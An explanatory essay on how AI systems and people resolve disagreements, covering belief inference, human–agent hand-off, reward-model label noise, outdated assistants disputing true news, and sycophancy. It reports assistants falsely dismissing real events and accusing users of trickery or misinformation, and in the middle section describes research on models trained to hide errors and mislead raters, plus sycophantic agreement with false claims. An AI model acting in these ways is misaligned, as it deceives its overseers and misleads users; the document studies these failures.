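A trip with a known goal, like those Reddy and colleagues use to estimate beliefs, would rule out a dislike of bridges as the explanation. It would show that her map differs from the assistant's, but not which map is right. Even with such trips, the boat software treated the driver's knowledge of the wind as an error.

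Telling her that the bridge is open tests her belief more directly. Suppose a driver with a false belief would accept the correction four times out of five, while one who has seen the barrier would ignore it. If she takes the bridge the next morning, the probability of a false belief rises from 33% to 75%. If she takes the long road again, it falls to 13%, and dislike and a wrong map have 43% each. The test misleads when people trust the assistant too much. A driver who has seen the barrier might assume it has since been removed, and her change of route would look like a corrected false belief until she found the bridge still closed.

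People's behavior after a correction can also reflect changes in beliefs other than the disputed one. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three user studies in which people faced with a contradiction tended to look for an explanation and revise their beliefs to fit it. These revisions do not always match what standard logical theories prescribe. For example, a driver told that the bridge is open might conclude that the roadworks have finished early, and then also expect the road beyond it to be clear.

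Asking her is the easiest test, and people may have little reason to lie. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a person gains nothing by deceiving an AI designed to maximise her preferences. But an honest answer reports T_H, which may differ from T. The same paper lists this difference as an open problem, since a person and an AI with identical preferences may still decide differently if their beliefs differ. Answers can also be incomplete. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* warns that people who think aloud may not express every change in their understanding.

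The assistant would do better to ask how she knows. "I saw the barrier this morning" is strong evidence of a closure. "My neighbour told me" is weaker evidence, and it also means the assistant shouldn't count her and the neighbour as two independent witnesses.

Checking the bridge and asking the person why she avoids it work well together. If the bridge is closed, the learner's map is wrong. If it is open, her answer shows whether she falsely believes it is closed or simply dislikes it.

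### When both have blind spots

Sometimes the learner can neither look nor ask, and has to decide from disagreements alone whether it or the person is more likely to be wrong in a given situation. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, studied an agent that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances. It drove well among cars and trucks but ignored the features that identify an ambulance. A person, who had demonstrated driving only on roads without trucks, recognised ambulances but drove badly near trucks. They define a blind spot as a kind of situation in which the agent or the person makes systematic and serious errors.

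Their method first works out which features of a scene predict the person's actions, and which of those the agent has learned to ignore. It then uses disagreements as rough evidence of who is at fault:

- In the simulator, the method takes the agent's policy to be correct. If the action it expects from the person would do much worse there, it marks a blind spot for the person.
- In the person's demonstrations, if the two disagree and a feature that the agent ignores is present, such as an ambulance, it marks a blind spot for the agent.
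- If they disagree and no such feature is present, it attributes the disagreement to the person's error.

It also has to estimate how common each kind of blind spot is. It assumes that every situation in the simulator is either safe or a blind spot for the person, and that every demonstrated situation is either safe or a blind spot for the agent. Suppose that 20% of the simulator's situations are blind spots for the person and 50% of the demonstrated situations are blind spots for the agent. Then 11% of real-world situations must be blind spots for the person, 44% blind spots for the agent, and 44% safe. In each situation, whoever is less likely to be in a blind spot takes control.

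Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on simulated highway driving and a game of catching falling fruit, with a program playing the person in both. Handing over control in this way did almost as well as the best possible hand-off rule and much better than leaving either the person or the agent in charge. The choice of features mattered a great deal. Trees were green in the simulator and red elsewhere, and a version that kept every feature treated red trees as a sign of the agent's blind spots, so it always gave the person control.

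The third rule attributes the error to the person by default. If a car's camera can detect barriers and the driver's detours coincide with them, the method will mark a blind spot for the car. But if the car can't sense whether a bridge is closed, the method will attribute the driver's detours around it to human error. The first rule has a similar weakness, since a bridge that is wrongly open in the simulator would make a well-informed driver look mistaken. The method also leaves out cases where the person and the agent are both wrong. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) extended their earlier work on blind spots by no longer assuming that the human helper and the agent's simulator policy were perfect, and their models performed better as a result.

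### Corrections in both directions

Research on how robots explain their plans has moved slowly toward letting people correct the robots. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) has a robot explain a surprising plan by finding the smallest change to the person's model of the task that would make the plan look optimal to them, while leaving the robot's own model unchanged. *Order Matters* (2020) builds on this idea and notes that an explanation may lead to an error report if the robot is wrong.

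Later methods let people say more but did not let them change the robot's conclusions. The robot in *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) learns about the person's model through dialogue, but assumes that this model approximates its own. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), the person can question and refute what the machine says. Every finished dialogue provably succeeds, but success means that the person has come to accept the machine's claim.

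*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) considers a case much like the bridge, in which the person may not know that a location is inaccessible. The person proposes one plan after another, and the machine refutes each until none is left. If the location had reopened but the machine's model still marked it as inaccessible, this procedure would lead the person to give up every plan that used it.

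*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that either the person or the robot starts with a correct model. When the person does something the robot did not predict, the robot says what it expected and what it saw, and asks for an explanation. A language model then decides what fact is missing and whether the robot or the person is missing it. The robot either updates its own model and says so, or tells the person the missing fact, which they repeat back.

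The work by Moorman and colleagues is the closest match to what the navigation assistant needs, but their proposed experiment avoids the hardest case. Each side would start with true but incomplete facts about hosting a dinner party, and the correct model is all the facts combined. Neither side would believe anything false, so the language model would never have to choose between contradictory claims. Moorman and colleagues had no results to report yet.

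*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user contradict the robot, an arm attached to a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why the robot can't open the microwave, for example, the system searches the robot's lists of known objects, objects currently in view and possible actions until it finds the reason, then explains it. If the robot says that the microwave is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system overwrites the robot's belief.

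If the robot has failed to see an object, the system can first use a model that interprets images to search the camera picture for what the user described. This model may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If the search still doesn't find the object, the system adds it to the robot's model based on what the user said and asks the user to guide the arm to it.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It explained missing objects correctly every time. It named the right unmet condition 79% of the time, for example that the robot had to grasp a bottle before pouring from it. This rose to 92% when they added a dictionary for obscure names, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Its suggestions for recovery were right 78% of the time. A model that had the picture but no access to the robot's beliefs did considerably worse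 throughout. The researchers also ran two sequences on the real robot. The first tested only the explanations, and in the second, corrections made blocked tasks available again.

These figures measure how well the system explains what the robot believes and suggests a remedy, but not how often users are right when they contradict it. The system assumes that users are right, at least about whether an appliance is open. That is a reasonable default for a user who is sitting in front of the microwave and can see it, but it would be a poor one for a driver repeating yesterday's radio report. A system that allows correction in both directions still needs a rule for deciding whose claim to accept.

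### How sure to be before overriding someone

The rule should depend on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the person is wrong. Overriding her when she is right costs C_o, and deferring to her when she is wrong costs C_d. The expected cost of overriding is (1 − p) × C_o and that of deferring is p × C_d, so the assistant should override only if

p > C_o / (C_o + C_d)

Suppose the driver does not mind bridges and is riding in an automated car. She asks for the long road, at a cost of 3. If the bridge is open, crossing it would cost 1, so deferring to her wastes 2. If it is closed, trying it and turning back would cost 5, so overriding her also wastes 2. The two losses are equal, so the threshold is 50%. If turning back would make her miss a flight and bring the cost of the trip to 21, C_o rises to 18 and the threshold to 90%.

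Now suppose the assistant thinks a false belief and a wrong map are equally likely. On the morning of the flight, overriding her has an expected loss of 9, and deferring to her has an expected loss of 1. A reliable look at the river would remove either risk, so it is worth up to 1 to her. An ordinary morning, when the two expected losses are equal, would be a good time to try the bridge, if she agrees, since the attempt would settle the question for later trips.

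Telling her that the bridge is open is usually safer than overriding her, because she can ignore the advice. Suppose a mistaken driver would follow it 80% of the time and a well-informed one 10% of the time. On an ordinary morning, advising her when she is right has an expected loss of 0.2, and staying silent when she is wrong has an expected loss of 1.6, so the assistant should speak if p is above 11%. With the flight at stake, the threshold rises to 53%. An assistant that considers her equally likely to be right or wrong should then ask what she knows before telling her anything.

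The same costs determine when other people's detours should change the advice to a new driver. If the map is wrong with probability w, the bridge has an expected cost of 1 + 4w, so the long road is better once w exceeds 50%. Seeing two independent drivers take the long road raises w to 51%, which is just enough. If the drivers might all have heard the same false report, and that is as likely as a wrong map, no number of them can raise w above 50%.

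Ramakrishnan and colleagues' hand-off rule compares only how likely the agent and the person are to err, which is right when their errors are equally harmful. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a mistake with a harm of 100, and a person has a 20% chance of one with a harm of 10. The rule would give the agent control, with an expected harm of 10, even though leaving the person in control would have an expected harm of 2.

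The assistant also cannot calculate C_o from its own map. If the map shows the bridge as open, sending her over it does no harm according to the map, so C_o and the threshold for overriding her are both zero. The designers have to include in C_o the harm of sending her to a closed bridge, even when the map shows no closure.

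## Language models that mistake their own error for the user's

Companies train chat assistants partly on people's comparisons of the assistants' answers. During training, a program may discard a rater's correct label because it conflicts with a learned model of preferences. After release, an assistant may tell a user she is mistaken when she is right, for instance when she knows about events more recent than its training data.

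Only the training step uses a preference learner in the strict sense. The learner is a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. It uses the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, known here as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where r is the score. A chat model that corrects a user is not itself running IRL, because it does not test candidate reward functions against her behaviour. But the question of who is wrong has the same structure: what she believes, what the model has learned and what is true can all differ.

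### Labels that the reward model disputes

Raters get tired and press the wrong button, so some training methods distrust part of what they record. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that people's intentions follow the Bradley–Terry model and that outside factors then reverse some of the labels. The probability of a reversal depends on the content and on how the two answers compare. With a single flip probability, ε, for every comparison, the idea comes to this:

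P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) × σ(Δ) + ε × σ(−Δ), with Δ = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose ε is 10% and a rater picks the answer that the reward model scores lower. The table shows the probability that her label is a flip and how strongly the label pushes the scores toward her choice, measured as the slope of the label's log-probability with respect to the score difference.

| Reward model's margin against her choice | Probability that the label is flipped | Push without flips in the model | Push with flips in the model |
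|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.003 |

In the ordinary model, a label has more influence the less likely it is under the reward model. When the model allows for flipped labels, a very unlikely label has almost no influence. This is useful if the rater pressed the wrong button. But if she noticed something the reward model gets wrong, her label does least to correct it where the reward model is most confident, because the formula allows for errors in the labels but not in the scores. This is less rigid than a map with a prior of zero, since the scores can still change, but a few dissenting labels will hardly change them.

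Correcting for flipped labels can mean treating all of a minority's labels as errors. If nine raters in ten choose A, the ordinary model gives A a lead of about 2.2, which predicts that one in ten will disagree. With the flip rate ε set to 10%, the formula fits the same labels best when everyone prefers A and every label for B is a flip. Estimating ε separately for each comparison, as *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes, could avoid this if the estimates are good, but someone still has to find out whether the tenth rater made a mistake or was right.

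### How many disputed labels are wrong?

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely across collections of human preferences. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer are noise, compared with 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. If 47.77% of SHP's labels were errors, the collection would be barely more informative than coin tosses. Many of the disputed labels more likely reflect differences of taste or knowledge. The same paper notes that preference data depends on subjective judgment and that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Dandekar and colleagues found that raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their preferences, so labels can also differ for reasons other than mistakes or taste.

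To make a cleaner test set, *RLTHF* (2025), which aims to reduce human labelling, trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed those that contradicted the model's predictions. These made up 25% of HH-RLHF, compared with the 38.97% in the other estimate, and 20% of TL;DR, a collection of comparisons between summaries. The experiments then used the reversed labels as the ground truth, so any rater whose label contradicted the reward model's prediction was automatically counted as wrong.

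Language models trained on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals. *RLTHF* takes this as a sign that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. That is reasonable, but it is little evidence about whether any one label was flipped correctly. The procedure flips 25 of every 100 labels in HH-RLHF. If 15 of those were wrong and 10 were right, flipping would reduce the total number of errors by five, but it would also replace ten correct human labels with wrong ones. Training on the flipped labels may also help simply because they are more consistent and so easier to learn.

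Rechecking the labels gives a more direct answer. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio, then asked people to recheck them. On average, 51% of the flagged labels they checked were wrong. If a similar figure held for preferences, where there are only two options, flipping every flagged label would correct about 51 in every 100 and make the other 49 wrong. It may not hold, since the labels in most of those datasets described what a picture or recording contained. A recheck of preferences is harder to interpret, because the second rater may have different tastes. It would be most informative when the comparison depends on a fact the second rater can check, such as whether a program runs.

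### When the rater really is misled

Sometimes the rater is wrong because she sees only part of what the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the rater judges the model by the average value of what she thinks may have happened, given what she can see.

Suppose that an agent has to install a program, and a successful installation is worth 1. The rater sees only the log. When the log is empty, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. The agent can also print a long, detailed log, which costs her 0.1 in time and attention:

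| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and hides the error | 0 | 0.8 |
| Succeeds with an empty log | 1 | 0.8 |
| Succeeds with a long log | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on a person's ratings rewards the agent for hiding errors when it fails and for showing off when it succeeds. Lang, Foote and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't the best must show at least one of the two. The agent need not intend to deceive, since training favours whatever earns higher ratings.

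Filtering labels against a reward model would not help. Everyone who sees the empty log makes the same mistake, so the reward model learns to predict the mistaken labels and the filter does not flag them. If one rater opens the computer and discovers that the program is missing, the filter would treat her label as noise.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) later tested this on people, who had a few minutes to judge a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task, though more time or better tools might have reduced these figures. As a remedy, Lang and Forré propose interpreting each rating according to what the rater believed she saw. This requires the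 learner to know more than the rater about what really happened, and when it does, it is correct to treat the rater as mistaken.

### A true report that looks false

An assistant's built-in knowledge stops at a cutoff date, when its training data ends. In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, *Wired* asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, it then attributed the supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also suggested that misinformation was the source. Claude and Google's assistant answered correctly.

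ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected a true premise and also suggested why the user might have come to believe it. The explanation would have been helpful if the event had been a hoax, but because the event was real, it gave the user a reason to distrust the accurate news she had read. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) makes this criticism and warns that confident answers like these may persuade people that somebody has manipulated them.

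*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes how, a few days after the capture, Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado had received the prize, which he had just seen mentioned in the *New York Times*. ChatGPT stuck to a false claim about recent history. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release. With training data only through 2024 and no internet connection, the model refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. It apologised once it had live information, and BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as claiming to suffer from "temporal shock".

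A model can also follow an instruction without taking the user's account as true. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a request for Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it was treating the text as fiction set in 2025, and it carried on editing. A writer who saw only the edited text might not notice unless the model changed a fact to improve the story.

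A coding tool with outdated knowledge can report correct code as a bug. In June 2025, a programmer posted *FALSE BUG* on the forum of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cursor's automatic reviewer had reported that the model name in the programmer's code, "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", was invalid because "Claude 4" did not exist, and that the earlier name, "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest", had been wrongly changed. Another user, in *Cursor Bugbot doesn't know iOS / Xcode 26 exists*, described the same reviewer rejecting Apple's iOS 26 and Xcode 26 and suggesting that the user had confused two kinds of version number. These are individual complaints, but Google's documentation for programmers says that coding agents often suggest discontinued models and outdated code because their training data ends at a set date.

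These incidents don't show how often assistants wrongly correct people, because a polite and accurate answer about Maduro would not have made the news. Not every error that an assistant defends comes from old data. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter "e" in a word and then defends its answer.

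### Why the date matters

An unfamiliar name in somebody's code may be a mistake, or it may be newer than the reviewer's training data. How likely each explanation is depends on how much time has passed. Suppose that 2 of every 100 names in submitted code are mistakes, and that each month after the cutoff, another 1 in 100 is a valid name the reviewer has never seen. After n months, the probability that an unfamiliar name is a mistake is

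2 / (2 + n)

That is 100% at the cutoff, 25% after six months and 14% after a year. A reviewer that behaves as if no time has passed will treat the programmer as certainly wrong when she is probably right. It can avoid this error without any information about the new name, as long as it allows for the months since its cutoff.

The obvious remedy is to put the current date in the model's instructions. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They measured what year a model takes it to be in two ways. They asked it for the year, and they also gave it sentence openings such as "In 2021 there" to see whether it was more likely to continue with a past form ("was" or "were") or a present or future one ("is", "are" or "will"). The model's implicit current year is the first year for which the present and future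 forms are more likely than the past ones. In 13 models not yet trained as assistants, the implicit year was on average about ten months from the end of their training data.

Stating a year in the instructions changed the year that models reported for 94.6% of the 351 years tested, but changed the implicit year for only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted years moved the implicit year to the target in only one of eight models. Directly editing the models' weights could shift either the reported year or the implicit year, but not both together. So a model may give the right date when asked and still treat the current year as the future in other ways.

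This result is consistent with Gemini 3 taking the newsletter for fiction, but does not explain it. The models tested were small, with published weights, such as OLMo 2 and Llama 3, and much weaker than current commercial assistants. The choice between "was" and "will" may also have little to do with whether a model accepts a news report. A better test would give a model the date, tell it about true events from after its cutoff, and count how often it accepted them.

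*RealFactBench* (2025) comes closer to this. It found that models were much worse at checking claims from 2025 onward than claims from before 2024. But this drop alone doesn't show whether a model tends to reject unfamiliar claims or accept them, and those two errors would need opposite remedies.

### Supplying newer information

Searching the web is a more direct remedy than stating a date, provided that the assistant does it. ChatGPT searched and answered correctly when Columbia University's Tow Center asked it the same question about Maduro two days after the attack. The version *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, and CJR points out that it is unlikely to have been retrained in two days, so CJR attributes the failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searches cost money and take time, so an automatic system decides which questions need one. Perplexity told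 *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to the answer.

That evidence is one question asked at two different times, and news coverage grew in between. Users of Google's models report a similar contrast between products. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the consumer app gave the right date while the developer version kept giving the year as 2024. One user suggested that the app had tools for looking up the date. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding tool added invented links to a user's website because it treated 2026 as the future, while the consumer app supplied real ones.

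Coding tests that compare models with and without current documentation provide better evidence. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Google's models 117 requests for code that uses the company's own software. An answer failed if it used one of the old software kits. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash passed 6.8% of the time. Schmid and McDonald then gave the models short instructions listing the current models and kits, and a tool for downloading the documentation. With both, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*.

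This shows that a capable model can put aside what it learned in training when given newer information. It does not measure how often the model would have told a programmer that her new code was wrong, because the model had to write code, not judge hers. Gemini 2.5 models gained much less than the newer ones. Schmid and McDonald also warn that users have to update the instructions by hand, and that outdated copies could eventually do more harm than good.

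Older and smaller models followed new documentation less readily. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes made to popular Python libraries after 2023 and gave 11 models a description of each change. About 75% of the programs the models wrote used the change, and of those, 42.55% ran. Adding full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own code raised that share by about 11 percentage points.

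The total failure rate greatly overstates how often models relied on old knowledge instead of new instructions. Among the programs that did not use the change, 16.4% of the errors came from using the old version, while 42.1% came from leaving the function out. Over half of the programs that used the change but failed to run had other mistakes, such as a wrong parameter.

A developer can also tell a model to treat the text it is given as true. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a user's text contradicts real-world facts, such as by claiming that crabs never existed, the model may fall back on its training data. It recommends telling the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session. That would keep the model from disputing a correct report about Maduro, but also from disputing the false claim about crabs.

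### Telling a user's belief from a fact

An assistant that disagrees with a user should at least recognise what she believes. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks whether she holds it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

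When users asked whether they held a particular belief, GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time if the belief was true, but only 64.4% of the time if it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models in the study averaged 95% when asked whether a third person held a false belief, compared with 62.6% when users asked about their own false beliefs.

The models' usual mistake was to answer whether a claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. The wording may be partly responsible. People seldom ask others what they themselves believe, so a model trained to be helpful might take the question as a request to check the claim. The tested models are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, the gap between first-person and third-person results suggests that the tested models could represent a false belief but often failed to attribute one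 to the user.

KaBLE does not cover cases where the user's knowledge is newer than the model's. Its false statements really are false, so a model that corrects the user is at least right about the facts. But a model that rejects a belief because it conflicts with its training data would presumably also reject a true belief about last week's news. That error would be less harmful if the model separated what the user believes from whether it is true. For example, the reply "You believe that Maduro has been captured, and I have no record of it" allows for the possibility that the model's records are out of date.

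### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Training an assistant to defer to users would reduce these false corrections, but it would worsen the opposite fault, known as sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives the example of a model agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5 because the user said so. It also recounts OpenAI's explanation of why ChatGPT once became excessively agreeable. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". In that case the users' feedback was misleading, and giving it less weight was the right correction.

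Models still give way to users in controlled tests. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight language models and found that they adopted the user's claim 15.0% of the time when the user simply repeated it. Fallacious arguments and emotional appeals worked slightly less well. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models pushed back less often on an error in an ordinary question than when asked to verify a statement containing the same error, even when they could recognise it. When they did correct the error, they often mixed the correction with agreement, so a user might miss it. They also challenged a false statement less often if the user attributed it to a textbook instead of a friend.

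It is generally sensible to give a textbook more credence and to reconsider after an objection. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yielded more often when their first answer was wrong, which suggests that they yield partly because they are unsure. They also abandoned a fair number of correct answers. Reasoning before answering protected correct answers more than incorrect ones.

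A single rate of giving way therefore says little about whether a model handles disagreement well. Suppose that a user objects to every answer, without giving a reason. Three models respond differently:

| Model | Correct answers it abandons | Wrong answers it corrects | Accuracy afterwards, if 80% right at first | Accuracy afterwards, if 20% right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
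| Seldom changes it | 5% | 10% | 78% | 27% |
| Often changes it | 10% | 60% | 84% | 66% |

A test that counted only abandoned correct answers would rank the third model last, although its final answers are the most accurate in both columns. The last column might represent questions about events after the cutoff, where the model's first answer is usually wrong and keeping that answer lowers accuracy far more.

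Studies have often measured whether models correct users' false beliefs, but not whether they wrongly "correct" true ones. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) asked models loaded questions about German political parties. It also collected responses to questions with true assumptions but did not analyse them, which it lists as a limitation. *Invisible Saboteurs* compared a model that always echoes the user with one that corrects the user's mistaken beliefs, but did not include a model that "corrects" beliefs that were right.

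*Room to Reconsider* (2026) measured both how often models abandoned correct answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. The balance depended on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. When models had room to reason, even an uninformative objection led them to find their own mistakes. Adjusting a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic also made it less likely to correct itself, which a developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed. The same model can commit both errors in one conversation. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) tested models that answer questions about videos, and scored how readily they accepted a valid correction after a mistake. The average score was 22.75 when a user's forceful false claim had caused the mistake, but only 4.26 when the mistake was explicitly endorsing a user's falsehood.

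For events after the cutoff, reasoning alone can do little to stop a model from both rejecting true reports and believing invented ones. Suppose a model without search hears true and invented reports that seem equally plausible to it. If it accepts 70% of them, it will reject 30% of the true ones and believe 70% of the invented ones. If it accepts 90%, it will reject only 10% of the true ones but believe 90% of the invented ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%. Judging plausibility helps with some reports, but the capture of a president by foreign troops would have seemed unlikely to anyone who had not seen the news. A search can reduce both errors, because many sites will soon report a real capture, but they should not report an invented one.
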